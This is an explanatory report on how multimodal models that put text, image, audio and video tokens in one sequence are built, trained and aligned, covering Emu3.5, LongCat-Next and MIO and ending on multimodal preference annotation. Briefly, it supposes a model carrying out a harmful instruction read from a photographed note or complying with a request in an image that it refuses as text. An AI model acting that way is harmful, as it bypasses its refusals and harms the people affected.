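# Aligning multimodal models that process text, images, video and audio as one token sequence

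## What it means to put text, images, video and audio in one sequence

A multimodal model is a neural network that processes more than one modality, or kind of data (text, images, video or audio). One family of these models puts all the data in a single ordered sequence. Suppose someone photographs a rash, records a spoken question about it and then types a follow-up. The model receives pieces of image, sound and text interleaved in one sequence, and a single main network, the backbone, processes the whole sequence. Some models in this family output only text, while others also generate images or speech.

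The items in the sequence are tokens. In text, a token is a word or a fragment of one, stored as an integer from a fixed vocabulary. The backbone is usually a transformer, a network that turns each token into a vector and then, layer after layer, updates every vector with information from other positions in the sequence through a step called attention. Little of this depends on language, so the approach extends to pictures, sound and anything else engineers can convert into vectors of the right length.

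Training starts with next-token prediction. At each position $t$ the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

a sum that grows whenever the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. As Xiao and Zhu (2025) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, the data supply their own correct answers here, so nobody has to label anything. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably do what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning therefore continues the training on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. Learning from human feedback comes after that. People look at two answers to the same input and mark one as better, which yields a preference pair, and training makes answers like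 the preferred one more likely. *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) names two main ways of doing this. Developers can fit a reward model, which scores answers as human judges would, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the score. Or they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

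The multimodal literature uses this word in two senses, and a reader who mixes them up will misread a good many abstracts.

Engineers often use "alignment" to mean matching representations across modalities. The standard example is CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder to pull the vectors of a picture and its caption together and push those of mismatched pairs apart. *Multi-modal Generative AI* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "alignment architectures" for designs that fit a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model. *MIO* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists "alignment pre-training" as its first training stage, which also means matching representations, not aligning the model with human values.

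The other sense of "alignment" concerns behaviour. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual definition, that an artificial agent is aligned when it tries to do what a human wants. According to *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), work on large multimodal models usually pursues the two kinds of alignment separately. A model can also achieve one without the other. For example, a model that matches pictures with words very well can read a harmful instruction in a photographed note and carry it out, while a model with worse matching might fail to read the note. From here on, "alignment" refers to behaviour.

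### Late, mid and early fusion

Fusion joins information from different modalities, and designs differ in where it happens. The roadmap *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) defines three regimes with formulas. In all three, $m_i$ is the input in modality $i$, and $E_i$ is that modality's encoder, a network that turns raw pixels or sound into feature vectors.

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{late}} = \mathcal{G}\big(\text{LLM}(\{\mathcal{P}_i(E_i(m_i))\}_{i=1}^{n})\big)$$

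In late fusion, each encoder processes its input separately. A small projection layer $\mathcal{P}_i$ reshapes the features to fit the input of a language model, and $\mathcal{G}$ is an output component attached afterwards. LLaVA (2023) is the usual example. According to the roadmap, the training signal never reaches the encoder, so the encoder cannot adapt to the language model.

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{mid}} = \text{Backbone}\big(\mathcal{C}(E_1(m_1), \dots, E_n(m_n))\big)$$

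Mid-fusion models still have encoders, but an operator $\mathcal{C}$, such as extra attention layers, injects the encoders' features into the intermediate layers of a joint backbone. Training also updates the encoders.

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{early}} = \text{Transformer}\Big(\bigcup_i \mathcal{T}(m_i)\Big)$$

In early fusion a tokenization step $\mathcal{T}$ maps every modality into one space and a single transformer does the rest.

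A workable definition of early fusion is that all modalities enter one transformer as tokens from the first layer and train together, however the tokens were prepared. An and colleagues say that early fusion bypasses "independent, frozen encoders entirely", which is too strong. As their own chapter on training shows, developers first train the networks that turn images and sound into codes, then freeze them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes converting images and audio into tokens once, during preprocessing, so that no vision or audio encoder runs when the model itself does.

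The roadmap also ranks the regimes and calls early fusion the "optimal pinnacle", which overstates the evidence. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models on images and text. Early and late fusion models trained from scratch with the same computing budget reached about the same loss on held-out data. Early fusion did slightly better at small budgets and needed fewer parameters, but more training tokens. All of these models were small (up to about 4 billion active parameters), produced only text, and took images in as continuous patches.

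Comparisons between finished models favour those with separate encoders, at least on understanding. Wang, Zhou and colleagues cite a score of 75.1 on the question-answering benchmark VQAv2 for Emu3, an early-fusion model, against 86.8 for LLaVA-1.6. *Emu3* (2024), the model's own report, calls it competitive with LLaVA-1.6, citing other benchmarks. LLaVA also builds on components that others had already trained, so the gap does not isolate the effect of fusion. These scores do not measure whether a model behaves as people intend.

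### What goes in and what comes out

Fusion depth leaves open the form in which a picture or a sound arrives. In the discrete version, a tokenizer replaces each piece of the image with the number of the closest entry in a codebook, a finite set of learned vectors. The model's vocabulary then grows by that many entries and becomes a shared vocabulary. *AR-Omni* (2026) writes it as a union,

$$\mathcal{V} = \mathcal{V}_{\text{text}} \cup \mathcal{V}_{\text{speech}} \cup \mathcal{V}_{\text{image}},$$

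with markers in the sequence for the start and end of each stretch of speech or image. An image code is now a vocabulary entry like any other. The loss given above applies to it unchanged, and the model can produce codes as well as take them in, after which a decoder turns them back into pixels or sound. The cost is that rounding to the nearest entry throws information away.

In the continuous version, the feature vectors go into the sequence unchanged. This avoids the rounding, but the plain next-token loss no longer applies because it needs a finite list of possible next items. Developers either give up on producing images from the backbone or add another loss for them. The two versions can also be combined. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that represents images and audio as both discrete tokens and continuous embeddings in one sequence.

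The modalities a model produces are a separate choice from those it takes in. An and colleagues distinguish models that take in several modalities and write only text, models that generate one particular non-text modality, and models that take in and produce several. Here, a unified model is one that both understands and generates at least one modality besides text. The difference matters for alignment because it determines what counts as the model's behaviour. Human judges compare only texts if a model only writes, but if it also draws or speaks, someone has to judge the pictures and the tone of voice too.

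### Four models against the definitions

*Emu3.5* (BAAI, 2025) describes the clearest example of a model built on discrete tokens. The model is a 34-billion-parameter transformer trained on roughly 13 trillion tokens with one next-token objective. Its vocabulary has 282,926 entries, of which 151,854 are for text and 131,072 for vision. It accepts text and images in any order and produces both. To prepare the video data, the team cut about 63 million internet videos into scenes, kept about one frame every four seconds on average, and ran speech recognition on the soundtrack. Video therefore enters the sequence as still frames with a transcript, and the transformer never receives music, tone of voice or the motion between frames. To produce video, the model generates keyframes, which a separate decoder turns into continuous video.

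The label "early fusion" is sometimes applied to models with a separately trained vision encoder, such as Llama 4. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), credits early fusion with letting the company pretrain one backbone jointly on text, images and video. It also describes a vision encoder, based on the earlier MetaCLIP model, that Meta trained separately alongside a frozen Llama model. The "vision tokens" are therefore continuous features from an encoder, and the output is text. The joint training fits the definition of early fusion given above, but the formula in the roadmap, read literally, excludes the encoder.

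Qwen2.5-Omni takes in text, images, audio and video and replies in text and speech. It uses two transformers, which the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) calls the Thinker and the Talker. Vision and audio encoders feed continuous features to the Thinker, which writes the text. The Talker takes the Thinker's internal representations and the written text and generates discrete speech tokens. To put a video's sound and pictures in one sequence, the team cuts it into two-second chunks and places each chunk's visual features before its audio features. Because the Thinker chooses the words and the Talker voices them, preference training can change the voice without changing the choice of words.

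Transfusion keeps one network and gives it two objectives. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Transfusion*, feed text in as ordinary tokens and images as continuous patch vectors. For text they use next-token prediction. For images they use diffusion, in which a model learns to remove noise step by step until a picture remains. The total is a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPM}},$$

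where the first term is the text loss and the second the diffusion loss. Attention differs as well: text positions draw only on what came before them, while patches of the same image draw on one another freely.

| Model | How images and sound enter | What comes out | Label in An and colleagues | By the definitions of Shukor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3.5 | Image codes in a shared vocabulary; sound only as a transcript | Text and images; video through a separate decoder | Early | Neither, since early fusion there rules out discrete image codes |
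| Llama 4 | Continuous features from a vision encoder | Text | Early, in the chapter on training | Late |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Continuous features from vision and audio encoders | Text; speech from a second transformer | Mid for pretraining, late for reinforcement learning | Late |
| Transfusion | Continuous image patches | Text and images | Early | Early, if one overlooks the pretrained image compressor |

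The schemes disagree because each classifies models by a different property. Shukor and colleagues classify them by whether they have a dedicated image encoder, and their "early fusion" requires that the image has not been quantized into discrete codes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues use the term in nearly the opposite way, typically for models with a visual tokenizer. The roadmap classifies models by which parameters are trained, and this can change between stages for the same model. The label is therefore a poor guide to interpreting a safety result. Knowing which components the preference training updated, and whether the model can produce anything other than text, is more helpful.

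### From the first mixed transformers to 2026

Present models developed from two lines of work. *NeoMME* (2026) traces one back to ViLT, which in 2021 ran image patches and words through the same layers, although its weights came from a pretrained vision model. Zhou and colleagues date the other line to 2021 as well. It converted images into discrete codes and trained an ordinary language model on them, at first mainly to generate pictures from captions.

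For a while, the dominant approach was to connect an existing vision encoder to an existing language model and train mostly the connection, which took less compute than training the whole model. Flamingo (2022), BLIP-2 (2023) and LLaVA (2023) all did this. Fuyu (2023) dropped the encoder and fed linearly projected image patches directly into a transformer, and Unified-IO 2 (2023) brought audio into a single encoder-decoder model.

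Several discrete designs then appeared in 2024. In February, AnyGPT added codes for images, speech and music to a language model's vocabulary. Chameleon followed in May with text and images. *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), which built on Chameleon at Meta, describes it as a single transformer trained on about 10 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, with each image taking up 1,024 positions. Emu3 and MIO came later that year, and MIO also covered speech and video frames.

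Zhou and colleagues challenged Chameleon's method almost immediately. They trained models with it alongside their own, and theirs matched its image captioning with 21.8% of the computation. Theirs also matched it on text with roughly 50 to 60% of the computation, which is harder to explain by lost image detail alone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues objected in turn that diffusion training adds noise to the images the model is supposed to understand.

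Neither design has prevailed. *LongCat-Next* (2026) puts language, vision and audio under one next-token objective, and Apertus 1.5, from October 2026, has 266,440 vocabulary entries, of which 131,072 are image codes and 4,096 are audio codes. But the roadmap's table of May 2026 lists sixteen models that take in several modalities and write only text, and it marks none of them as using a unified discrete scheme. This group includes the largest models in the table, such as Kimi K2.5 with a trillion parameters. *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025), a survey, notes that text and images dominate, while sound, video and music remain underrepresented. Most safety experiments use the popular designs, so there is less evidence on fully discrete models than their prominence in the literature would suggest.

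### What the leading laboratories disclose

Meta's account of Llama 4 is fairly open by industry standards. It gives the parameter counts, the origin of the vision encoder and the order of the later training stages (fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then DPO). It leaves out how many positions an image occupies in the sequence and whether the encoder was still being trained during joint pretraining.

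Much less is publicly known about how the best-known closed models are built. An and colleagues restricted their table to open-source models and technical reports with a verifiable architecture. It includes Google's open Gemma 4 models but no GPT, Gemini or Claude model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe OpenAI's GPT-4o as the first model to accept and generate multimodal tokens within one unified network, but note that it is closed, so outsiders cannot check how its parts fit together.

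Published descriptions of Gemini disagree. Wang, Zhou and colleagues classify it as early fusion, like Fuyu. Lin and colleagues group it with systems that join modality-specific encoders or decoders, and contrast it with Chameleon on that point. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe it as taking continuous input and producing discrete output. These accounts may be partly compatible, and all of them concern versions from 2023 and 2024; later versions may differ. If a test finds that a current closed model refuses a typed request but complies with the same request in a picture, the test cannot show whether this is because of how the picture entered the sequence.

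## How images and sound become tokens, and how the mixed sequence is trained

The backbone of a fully discrete model receives images and sound only as codes assigned by a tokenizer. Developers freeze the tokenizer before they train the backbone. If the tokenizer drops a detail, no later training of the backbone can recover it, including training on human preferences.

Nearly all the figures in this section come from three fully discrete models: Emu3.5 (text and images), LongCat-Next (text, images and audio) and the older MIO (text, images, speech and video frames).

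### Rounding an image to a codebook

The basic method is vector quantization. An encoder network shrinks the image to a coarse grid and places a vector $z$ in each cell. The quantizer compares $z$ with the $K$ learned vectors in the codebook, $e_1, \dots, e_K$, and keeps only the index of the closest one:

$$k = \arg\min_{j} \lVert z - e_j \rVert .$$

To rebuild the image, the decoder looks up $e_k$ for every cell and draws from the resulting grid. The backbone receives only the indices.

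Developers train the encoder and decoder so that the rebuilt image resembles the original. The rounding step blocks almost all of the training signal, because a small change in $z$ usually leaves $k$ unchanged. *LongCat-Next* describes one remedy, which updates the codebook without gradients. Each entry moves towards the average of the vectors recently assigned to it, much as in k-means clustering. Rarely used entries restart from vectors in the current batch, because unused entries reduce the codebook's effective size. An extra loss term keeps the encoder's vectors close to their assigned entries.

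Emu3.5 compresses raw images about 360-fold using IBQ, a variant of vector quantization. According to *Emu3.5*, the tokenizer reduces each side of the image 16-fold and has 131,072 codebook entries. (An and colleagues give 32,768 in their roadmap, but only the *Emu3.5* figure fits the model's total vocabulary of 282,926.) An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells, or 4,096 tokens. Since $131{,}072 = 2^{17}$, each token carries at most 17 bits, and the whole image comes to about 8.7 kB. The raw pixels, at three bytes each, take up 3.1 MB, and a JPEG of the same picture would typically need a few hundred kilobytes.

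### What happens to small print

The details that survive a reduction of this size depend on what the tokenizer's training rewards. Emu3.5 combines several losses, including one for reconstruction, one for perceptual similarity and one from a second network that scores how real an image looks. None of these losses gives a decimal point on a medicine label more weight than a speck of the same size elsewhere. The team did add images rich in text and faces to the training data, which suggests that it expected the tokenizer to have trouble with them.

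It also tested the tokenizer without the backbone, by encoding and rebuilding images of 512 by 512 pixels and measuring how much of the text in them remained readable. With the standard decoder, 13% of small text, 40% of medium-sized text and 72% of large text remained readable. Older tokenizers did much worse in the same comparison. Chameleon's, for example, preserved 0.6% of small text and 31% of large text. An optional diffusion decoder raised Emu3.5's figures to 19% for small text and 81.5% for large text from the same codes, so the standard decoder had not used all the information in them. The diffusion decoder did not help with faces. Rebuilt faces had an average similarity score of 0.22 to the originals with either decoder, and no tokenizer in the comparison exceeded 0.24.

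These scores measure what a decoder can redraw from the codes, which is not quite the same as what the backbone can read from them. A backbone trained on enough text-rich images might do better or worse than the decoder. Resolution also matters, because doubling a photograph's width and height gives the same line of text four times as many tokens. Even so, a score of 13% is a reason to worry about using such a model to check a dosage or an expiry date in a photograph of a whole shelf.

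The diffusion decoder starts from Stable Diffusion 3.5, an existing image generator, and produces images at twice the standard decoder's resolution, so it has to supply fine detail that the codes do not specify. Some of what a viewer sees therefore comes from a network that training the backbone does not change.

### Rounding the remainder again

A larger codebook loses less information, but each additional bit doubles the number of entries. Residual vector quantization gets more bits from fewer entries by rounding several times. For example, if a codebook has the entries 0, 10 and 20, the number 13 rounds to 10, which leaves a remainder of 3. A second codebook with the entries −4, 0 and 4 rounds this remainder to 4, and the sum, 14, is closer to 13 than 10 was. Together, the two codebooks have six entries but can express nine values.

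For vectors the recipe is the same. Starting from the projected feature $r_0$, each level $l$ rounds what the previous levels left over:

$$\hat q_l = \mathrm{VQ}(r_{l-1}), \qquad r_l = r_{l-1} - \hat q_l, \qquad \hat z = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \hat q_l .$$

LongCat-Next uses eight levels of 16,384 entries each for images. Each grid cell can take $2^{112}$ values, although the model stores only about 131,000 codebook vectors, the same number as Emu3.5. The LongCat team compared how well different quantizers preserved the encoder's features and found that two levels did only slightly better than plain vector quantization, while eight did much better.

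The eight codes of a cell share one position in the sequence. To read a cell, the model looks up a learned vector for each code and adds the eight vectors. To generate a cell, a small network called the DepthTransformer expands the backbone's output at that position into eight codes. Each cell covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a 1,024 by 1,024 image takes up about 1,300 positions and is stored in about 18 kB. This is twice as much data as Emu3.5 stores, in a third as many positions.

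### LongCat-Next's "semantic completeness"

More bits do not guarantee that the tokenizer keeps the right ones. The LongCat team proposes a criterion for this, which it names semantic completeness. Let $x$ be an image, $c$ its codes, $q$ any question about the image and $a$ the best answer. The codes are semantically complete if

$$P(a \mid q, c) \approx P(a \mid q, x),$$

which means that someone who has only the codes can answer as well as someone who has the picture. The team derives two requirements from this. The codes must support questions as fine as reading text, and a decoder must be able to rebuild the image's structure and texture from them. To get there, the team quantizes the features of an encoder that has already learned to answer questions about images (the one from Qwen2.5-VL), instead of training an encoder mainly to reproduce pixels.

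The most informative test compares discrete codes with continuous features in a smaller model built on Qwen-7B. After about 4 billion training tokens, the discrete version was well behind, scoring 598 against 779 on the text-reading benchmark OCRBench and 78.0 against 88.2 on DocVQA, which asks questions about documents. After about 305 billion tokens, the gap had nearly closed, with 844 against 858 on OCRBench and 96.0 for both on DocVQA. The team attributes the early gap to the backbone having to learn its vectors for the codes from random starting values, whereas continuous features already carry meaning, and concludes that discrete modelling has no inherent performance ceiling.

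That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The criterion compares the codes with the image, but the experiment compares them with continuous features from a vision encoder. If the encoder has already lost the fine print in an image, both versions fail to read it and the comparison still shows parity. The criterion also covers any question, while benchmarks include only the questions their authors chose. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that, with enough data, rounding reduces performance on standard benchmarks only slightly beyond whatever the encoder has already lost.

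A second test measured how well a light decoder could rebuild images from the output of various frozen encoders, before any rounding. A vision transformer with random weights did best, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 30.5 decibels, against 21.9 for its pretrained counterpart and 18.2 for the Qwen encoder. The team takes this as evidence that the shortcut connections between layers carry pixel information through the network whether or not it was trained to keep it. The result is also a reason not to treat good reconstruction as a sign of understanding, since the best-scoring network was untrained. The team acknowledges that its frozen encoder limits fine detail and that its decoder is meant to reproduce the right content more than the exact pixels.

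The full-size LongCat-Next scores 86.5 out of 100 on OCRBench, compared with 90.3 for Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with continuous features and a similar number of active parameters. But LongCat-Next makes fewer errors than Qwen3-VL on OmniDocBench, which tests the parsing of whole documents. The two models differ in training data as well as in how they represent images, so neither result isolates the effect of the codes.

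### Sound at 12.5 steps a second

LongCat-Next treats audio similarly. An encoder that starts from Whisper, a speech recognition model, extracts features, and the tokenizer reduces their rate by a factor of four, to 12.5 steps a second. An eight-level residual quantizer then rounds each step. The first codebook has about 8,000 entries, the next two have 4,000 and 2,000, and the remaining five have 1,000 each. Each step therefore takes about 86 bits, or 134 bytes a second. Uncompressed speech at the decoder's output quality takes about 48,000 bytes a second.

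Training on reconstruction alone would not teach the tokenizer which of those bits matter to a listener. The team therefore added a second objective, in which a small frozen language model, Qwen3-1.7B, had to answer questions and transcribe speech from the codes. This was meant to preserve tone and background sounds as well as words. Compared with Qwen3-Omni, which takes in continuous audio features, LongCat-Next makes somewhat more transcription errors (1.63% against 1.22% on clean English recordings) and is worse at identifying vocal sounds such as coughs and laughter (85.9 against 91.6). It is slightly better at recognizing the setting of a recording. Again, these are different models with different training data.

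In MIO, Wang and colleagues used a less compact scheme. The speech tokenizer has 50 steps a second and eight codebooks, of which they kept four, one mostly for content and three for timbre. Each code takes its own position in the sequence, so a second of speech takes 200 tokens and a 15-second clip about 3,000. When they alternated content and timbre codes, the noisy timbre codes disrupted the prediction of later tokens, and training for speech generation hardly converged, so they put all the content codes first. For speech understanding they dropped the timbre codes, which leaves the model with little more than the words and little chance of detecting that a caller sounds frightened.

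| Tokenizer | What one position covers | Bits per position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3.5, images | 16 × 16 pixels | 17 | 4,096 positions, 8.7 kB for 1,024 × 1,024 pixels |
| LongCat-Next, images | 28 × 28 pixels | 112 | About 1,300 positions, 18 kB for 1,024 × 1,024 pixels |
| MIO, images | 1/32 of the image's code | 13 | 32 positions, 52 bytes for 224 × 224 pixels |
| LongCat-Next, audio | 0.08 seconds | About 86 | 12.5 positions, 134 bytes a second |
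| MIO, speech | One of four codes for 0.02 seconds | 10 | 200 positions, 250 bytes a second |

The bits, bytes and LongCat-Next image positions in the table follow from the codebook sizes and rates in the three reports. The bits and bytes are upper limits, because a tokenizer that uses some codebook entries more often than others conveys less information per token.

When LongCat-Next speaks, it also writes the words it is saying. It can finish a stretch of text before speaking it, or generate text and sound in parallel, with the sound a few steps behind. Training used random delays so that one model could do both. Parallel generation starts the speech sooner but is somewhat less accurate, scoring 75.0 rather than 80.3 on a set of spoken reasoning questions and 79.3 rather than 81.7 on a set of general ones.

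### Video as keyframes and timed text

Emu3.5 needs no new kind of token for video frames and transcripts, but they have to be put in order. The team takes the middle frame of each short scene and frames at regular intervals from each long one, and records the time of each frame. Every word in the transcript has a timestamp, and a program splits the transcript into phrases at pauses and sentence boundaries. Sorting the frames and phrases by time produces a sequence that alternates between pictures and a few sentences of text.

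In the first stage of training, a frame takes up to 1,024 tokens and the sequence holds 32,768, so 32 full-size frames fill it and leave no room for text. At the average rate of 0.27 frames a second, those frames cover about two minutes of video, while the average video in the collection lasts six and a half minutes. MIO uses 32 tokens a frame, so it could fit many more frames, but each holds very little visual information.

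### One loss over the mixed sequence

Once everything is a token, the loss is almost the one for text. The only addition is a weight $w$ that depends on $m(t)$, the modality of the token at position $t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} w_{m(t)} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) .$$

MIO sets every loss weight to 1. In pretraining, Emu3.5 uses 1 for text and 0.5 for images to keep image tokens from dominating the loss. With a 100-token caption and a 1,024-token image, the image makes up 91% of the total weight (1,024 of 1,124) when both weights are 1, and still 84% (512 of 612) when the image weight is 0.5. Giving the caption and the image equal total weight would require an image weight of about 0.1. For a 4,096-token image, the share at a weight of 0.5 is 95%.

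By this arithmetic, training on text and images together can mean training mostly on images within a given example. But a token type's share of the loss weight doesn't determine how much the model learns from it, because some tokens are easy to predict and contribute small gradients, while others remain unpredictable however long training lasts. Long text-only documents elsewhere in the data also shift the overall balance toward text.

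The LongCat team goes further and sets the weight to zero for some audio. Predicting raw sound without text to guide it is very hard, and the team found that training a model to do so can damage its ability to continue from one modality to another. In transcription data and in sequences that alternate sound with text, the model therefore receives the audio as context but isn't trained to predict it.

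### Why a shared softmax is unstable

The model's last step turns scores into probabilities with a softmax. If token $i$ has score $s_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{s_j},$$

and in a shared vocabulary the sum runs over text and image tokens alike. An and colleagues argue that this creates a contest. Text and image tokens differ in how predictable they are, yet the same weights serve both. Each modality can gain probability by pushing its scores up, the other responds in kind, and on large datasets the numbers inside the network grow until training diverges.

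The loss does not keep the scores from growing, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding very large scores erases the small differences that training depends on.

Two common remedies act at different points. QK-Norm works inside attention, which has a softmax of its own. There, the score between two positions is the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector, and it grows with their lengths. QK-Norm normalizes both vectors first, which limits how large the score can get. The z-loss works on the output softmax by adding a small penalty,

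$$10^{-5} \cdot \log^2 Z,$$

which is lowest when $Z = 1$. This removes the freedom to add a constant to every score.

An and colleagues describe both QK-Norm and z-loss as essential for early fusion. Their main evidence is that Chameleon's training diverged about a fifth of the way through without QK-Norm. This is strong evidence for one family of models, but it does not establish a general rule. Emu3.5 uses QK-Norm, and its report does not mention z-loss. LongCat-Next avoids part of the problem because its text tokens and image codes share a backbone without competing in one softmax. *LongCat-Next* reports that text has its own output layer and that image and audio codes go through the DepthTransformer, although the roadmap lists the model among those that process all modalities in the same softmax layer.

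### Why the mixture needs a schedule

No fixed ratio of text, images and sound works throughout training, partly because new tokens start out meaningless. If a backbone already handles text well, the random vectors for thousands of new image codes at first act as noise. Developers therefore tend to begin with clean pairs, such as an image and its caption, and bring in longer and messier sequences later. A network also gets worse at a modality it is no longer trained on, so some of the earlier data has to stay in the mixture.

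MIO's three stages of pretraining illustrate both points. The ratios below give the number of examples each processor handled in a step:

| Stage | Image–text pairs | Text only | Interleaved images, text and video | Speech–text pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alignment | 12 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. Interleaving | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3. Speech | 2 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Image–text pairs dominate the training data in the first stage, then drop to what the team considered the minimum needed to prevent forgetting, and speech dominates at the end.

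Ratios like these are hard to compare across models because, as An and colleagues point out, developers measure image data in images, audio in hours and text in tokens, and models learn the modalities at different speeds. Raising the image resolution from 512 to 1,024 pixels a side also changes the balance of the loss, because the same images produce four times as many tokens.

The LongCat team ran a small experiment to test whether learning to understand images and learning to generate them help or hinder each other. It trained one model on 100 billion tokens of image understanding, one on 100 billion tokens of image generation, and one on 50 billion of each. After the team adjusted the loss curves for the smaller amount of data per task, the mixed model's loss was 0.006 higher than the single-task model's on understanding and 0.02 lower on generation. The team infers that learning to understand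 images helps the model generate them, and that learning to generate them barely harms understanding. The result depends on that adjustment, and it concerns loss rather than the quality of answers.

### How Emu3.5 was trained

Emu3.5 has two stages of pretraining, both of which draw more than half of their data from video:

| Data | Stage 1 (10.3 trillion tokens) | Stage 2 (3.5 trillion tokens) |
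|---|---|---|
| Interleaved video frames and transcripts | 55% | 55% |
| Text only | 20% | 18% |
| Image–text pairs | 20% | 16% |
| Video–text pairs | 5% | 8% |
| Image editing and similar tasks | 0% | 3% |

The first stage uses nearly unprocessed frames and transcripts. The second stage removes blurred and repetitive frames, scores the transcripts with a language model, and adds captions and summaries written by other models. It also raises the limit per image from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens and cuts the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$. During the first stage, the loss fell steadily on nine held-out datasets, including some with kinds of task that were not in the pretraining data.

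Supervised fine-tuning comes next. *Emu3.5* gives its size as 150 billion "samples", but this must mean tokens, because the report's breakdown by task is in tokens and adds up to 150 billion, and multiplying the number of training steps by the batch size and sequence length gives the same total. Creating and editing images from instructions is the largest share, at 56.2 billion tokens. Illustrated how-to guides have 22.5 billion, exploration of virtual scenes 17.5 billion, robot manipulation 14.1 billion and illustrated stories 10.1 billion. The remaining 29.7 billion cover what the team calls general tasks, which combine ordinary text instructions, questions about images and text-to-image generation, so at most a fifth of the fine-tuning teaches the model to answer a person in words alone.

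The team also changed the image weight during fine-tuning. They set it to 1.0 in the first round, at lower resolution, and returned it to 0.5 in the second, when larger images added more tokens. They then used reinforcement learning with image and text rewards.

Predicting an image's 4,096 tokens one at a time took 512 seconds in a plain implementation. In a short final stage, the team trained the model on a few billion tokens to start from noise and refine all of an image's tokens together, while still generating text one token at a time. This cut the time to 22 seconds per image, and scores on image benchmarks hardly changed.

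### How LongCat-Next was trained

LongCat-Next used about 2 trillion tokens in four stages, far fewer than Emu3.5:

| Stage | What the team trained | Sequence length | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-alignment | Vectors for the new codes, and the DepthTransformer | 8,000 | Captioned images; speech with transcripts; plain and interleaved audio |
| Pretraining | Everything except the tokenizers | 8,000 | Adds text, interleaved images and text, text reading, object location and image generation |
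| Mid-training | The same | 32,000 | Adds long reasoning, video, screenshots of software and spoken dialogue |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The same | 64,000 | Selected instructions and reasoning; spoken instructions; long texts |

In the first row, the backbone stays frozen until the new codes have acquired some meaning. This contradicts the roadmap's generalization that early-fusion models train all their parts together from the first step.

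The team discloses the makeup of its audio data but not the overall split between text, images and sound. Of the audio data, 40% is speech that the model generates from text, 44% alternates recordings with text or with text-guided speech, and 11% is transcription. The team kept 3.2 million of 19.9 million hours of web audio after removing duplicates, noise and recordings on which two speech recognizers disagreed. It also reduced the share of synthetic-sounding voices that appeared too often, then added 1.2 million hours of its own synthetic speech.

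The image-generation data was repetitive because web images include so many portraits and common objects. The team grouped the images into millions of clusters by content, deleted near-duplicates within the crowded clusters and sampled more often from the sparse ones, so that rare plants and scientific instruments would appear often enough for the model to learn them.

### Text models underneath, and no safety data on record

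Emu3.5 starts from Qwen3, LongCat-Next from LongCat-Flash-Lite and MIO from Yi-6B-Base. All three starting points are language models that had already learned from large amounts of text, so none of the multimodal models learned all modalities at once. In the titles and abstracts of such reports, "native" describes the architecture and the later training, not the model's whole history.

This matters for alignment because the multimodal stages can overwrite what the text model had learned. The LongCat team says its model keeps its language abilities, and it scores a respectable 84.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 87.1 for Qwen3-Omni and 89.3 for the text model Qwen3-Next. But the published comparison leaves out LongCat-Flash-Lite, the one model that would show how much language ability was lost by adding modalities. Caution is also harder to test than knowledge, and good scores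 on knowledge tests don't show whether the model still refuses what it learned to refuse in text.

Neither *Emu3.5* nor *LongCat-Next* mentions removing dangerous or abusive material from the training data, or adding data meant to teach safe behaviour, such as examples in which the model declines a request. Both explain at length how the data was filtered for sharpness, attractive composition, watermarks, duplicates and accurate captions. Either team may have taken safety steps without reporting them. *Emu3.5* also does not specify whether training started from a base version of Qwen3 or one already trained to follow instructions and refuse some of them. If Emu3.5 complies with a harmful request, an outsider therefore cannot tell from the report whether multimodal training removed a tendency to refuse or the starting model never had one.

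## Collecting human preferences about answers that mix text, images and sound

A preference pair records a single choice between two answers, even when each answer combines several kinds of media. If someone asks how to repot an orchid, one answer might have clear instructions and a misleading drawing, while the other has a good drawing but instructions that leave out a step. The judge has to pick one, and the record does not show whether the instructions or the drawing decided the choice.

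### What the judges look at

*Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset of about 200,000 preference annotations for eight tasks. The tasks include text chat, answering questions about images, video and audio, and generating images, video, audio, or text mixed with images. Three criteria apply to every task: whether the answer follows the prompt, whether it respects logic and physics, and how much useful detail it gives.

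The other criteria depended on the type of output. Annotators assessed text for clarity, images for qualities such as lighting and colour, and audio for noise and abrupt changes. They assessed video for smooth transitions between frames, a coherent story and natural motion. If an answer combined text and images, they also checked whether the two matched in content and style. They gave each answer 0 to 3 points per criterion and explained the score. They used GPT-4o to help with text and images and Gemini 1.5 Pro to help with video and audio, so the resulting preferences are not purely human.

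Separate criteria help explain why an answer lost, but judges still have to decide which criterion matters more. For example, one video might show the right glass bouncing like rubber, which fails on motion, while the other shows the wrong glass breaking realistically, which fails on following the prompt.

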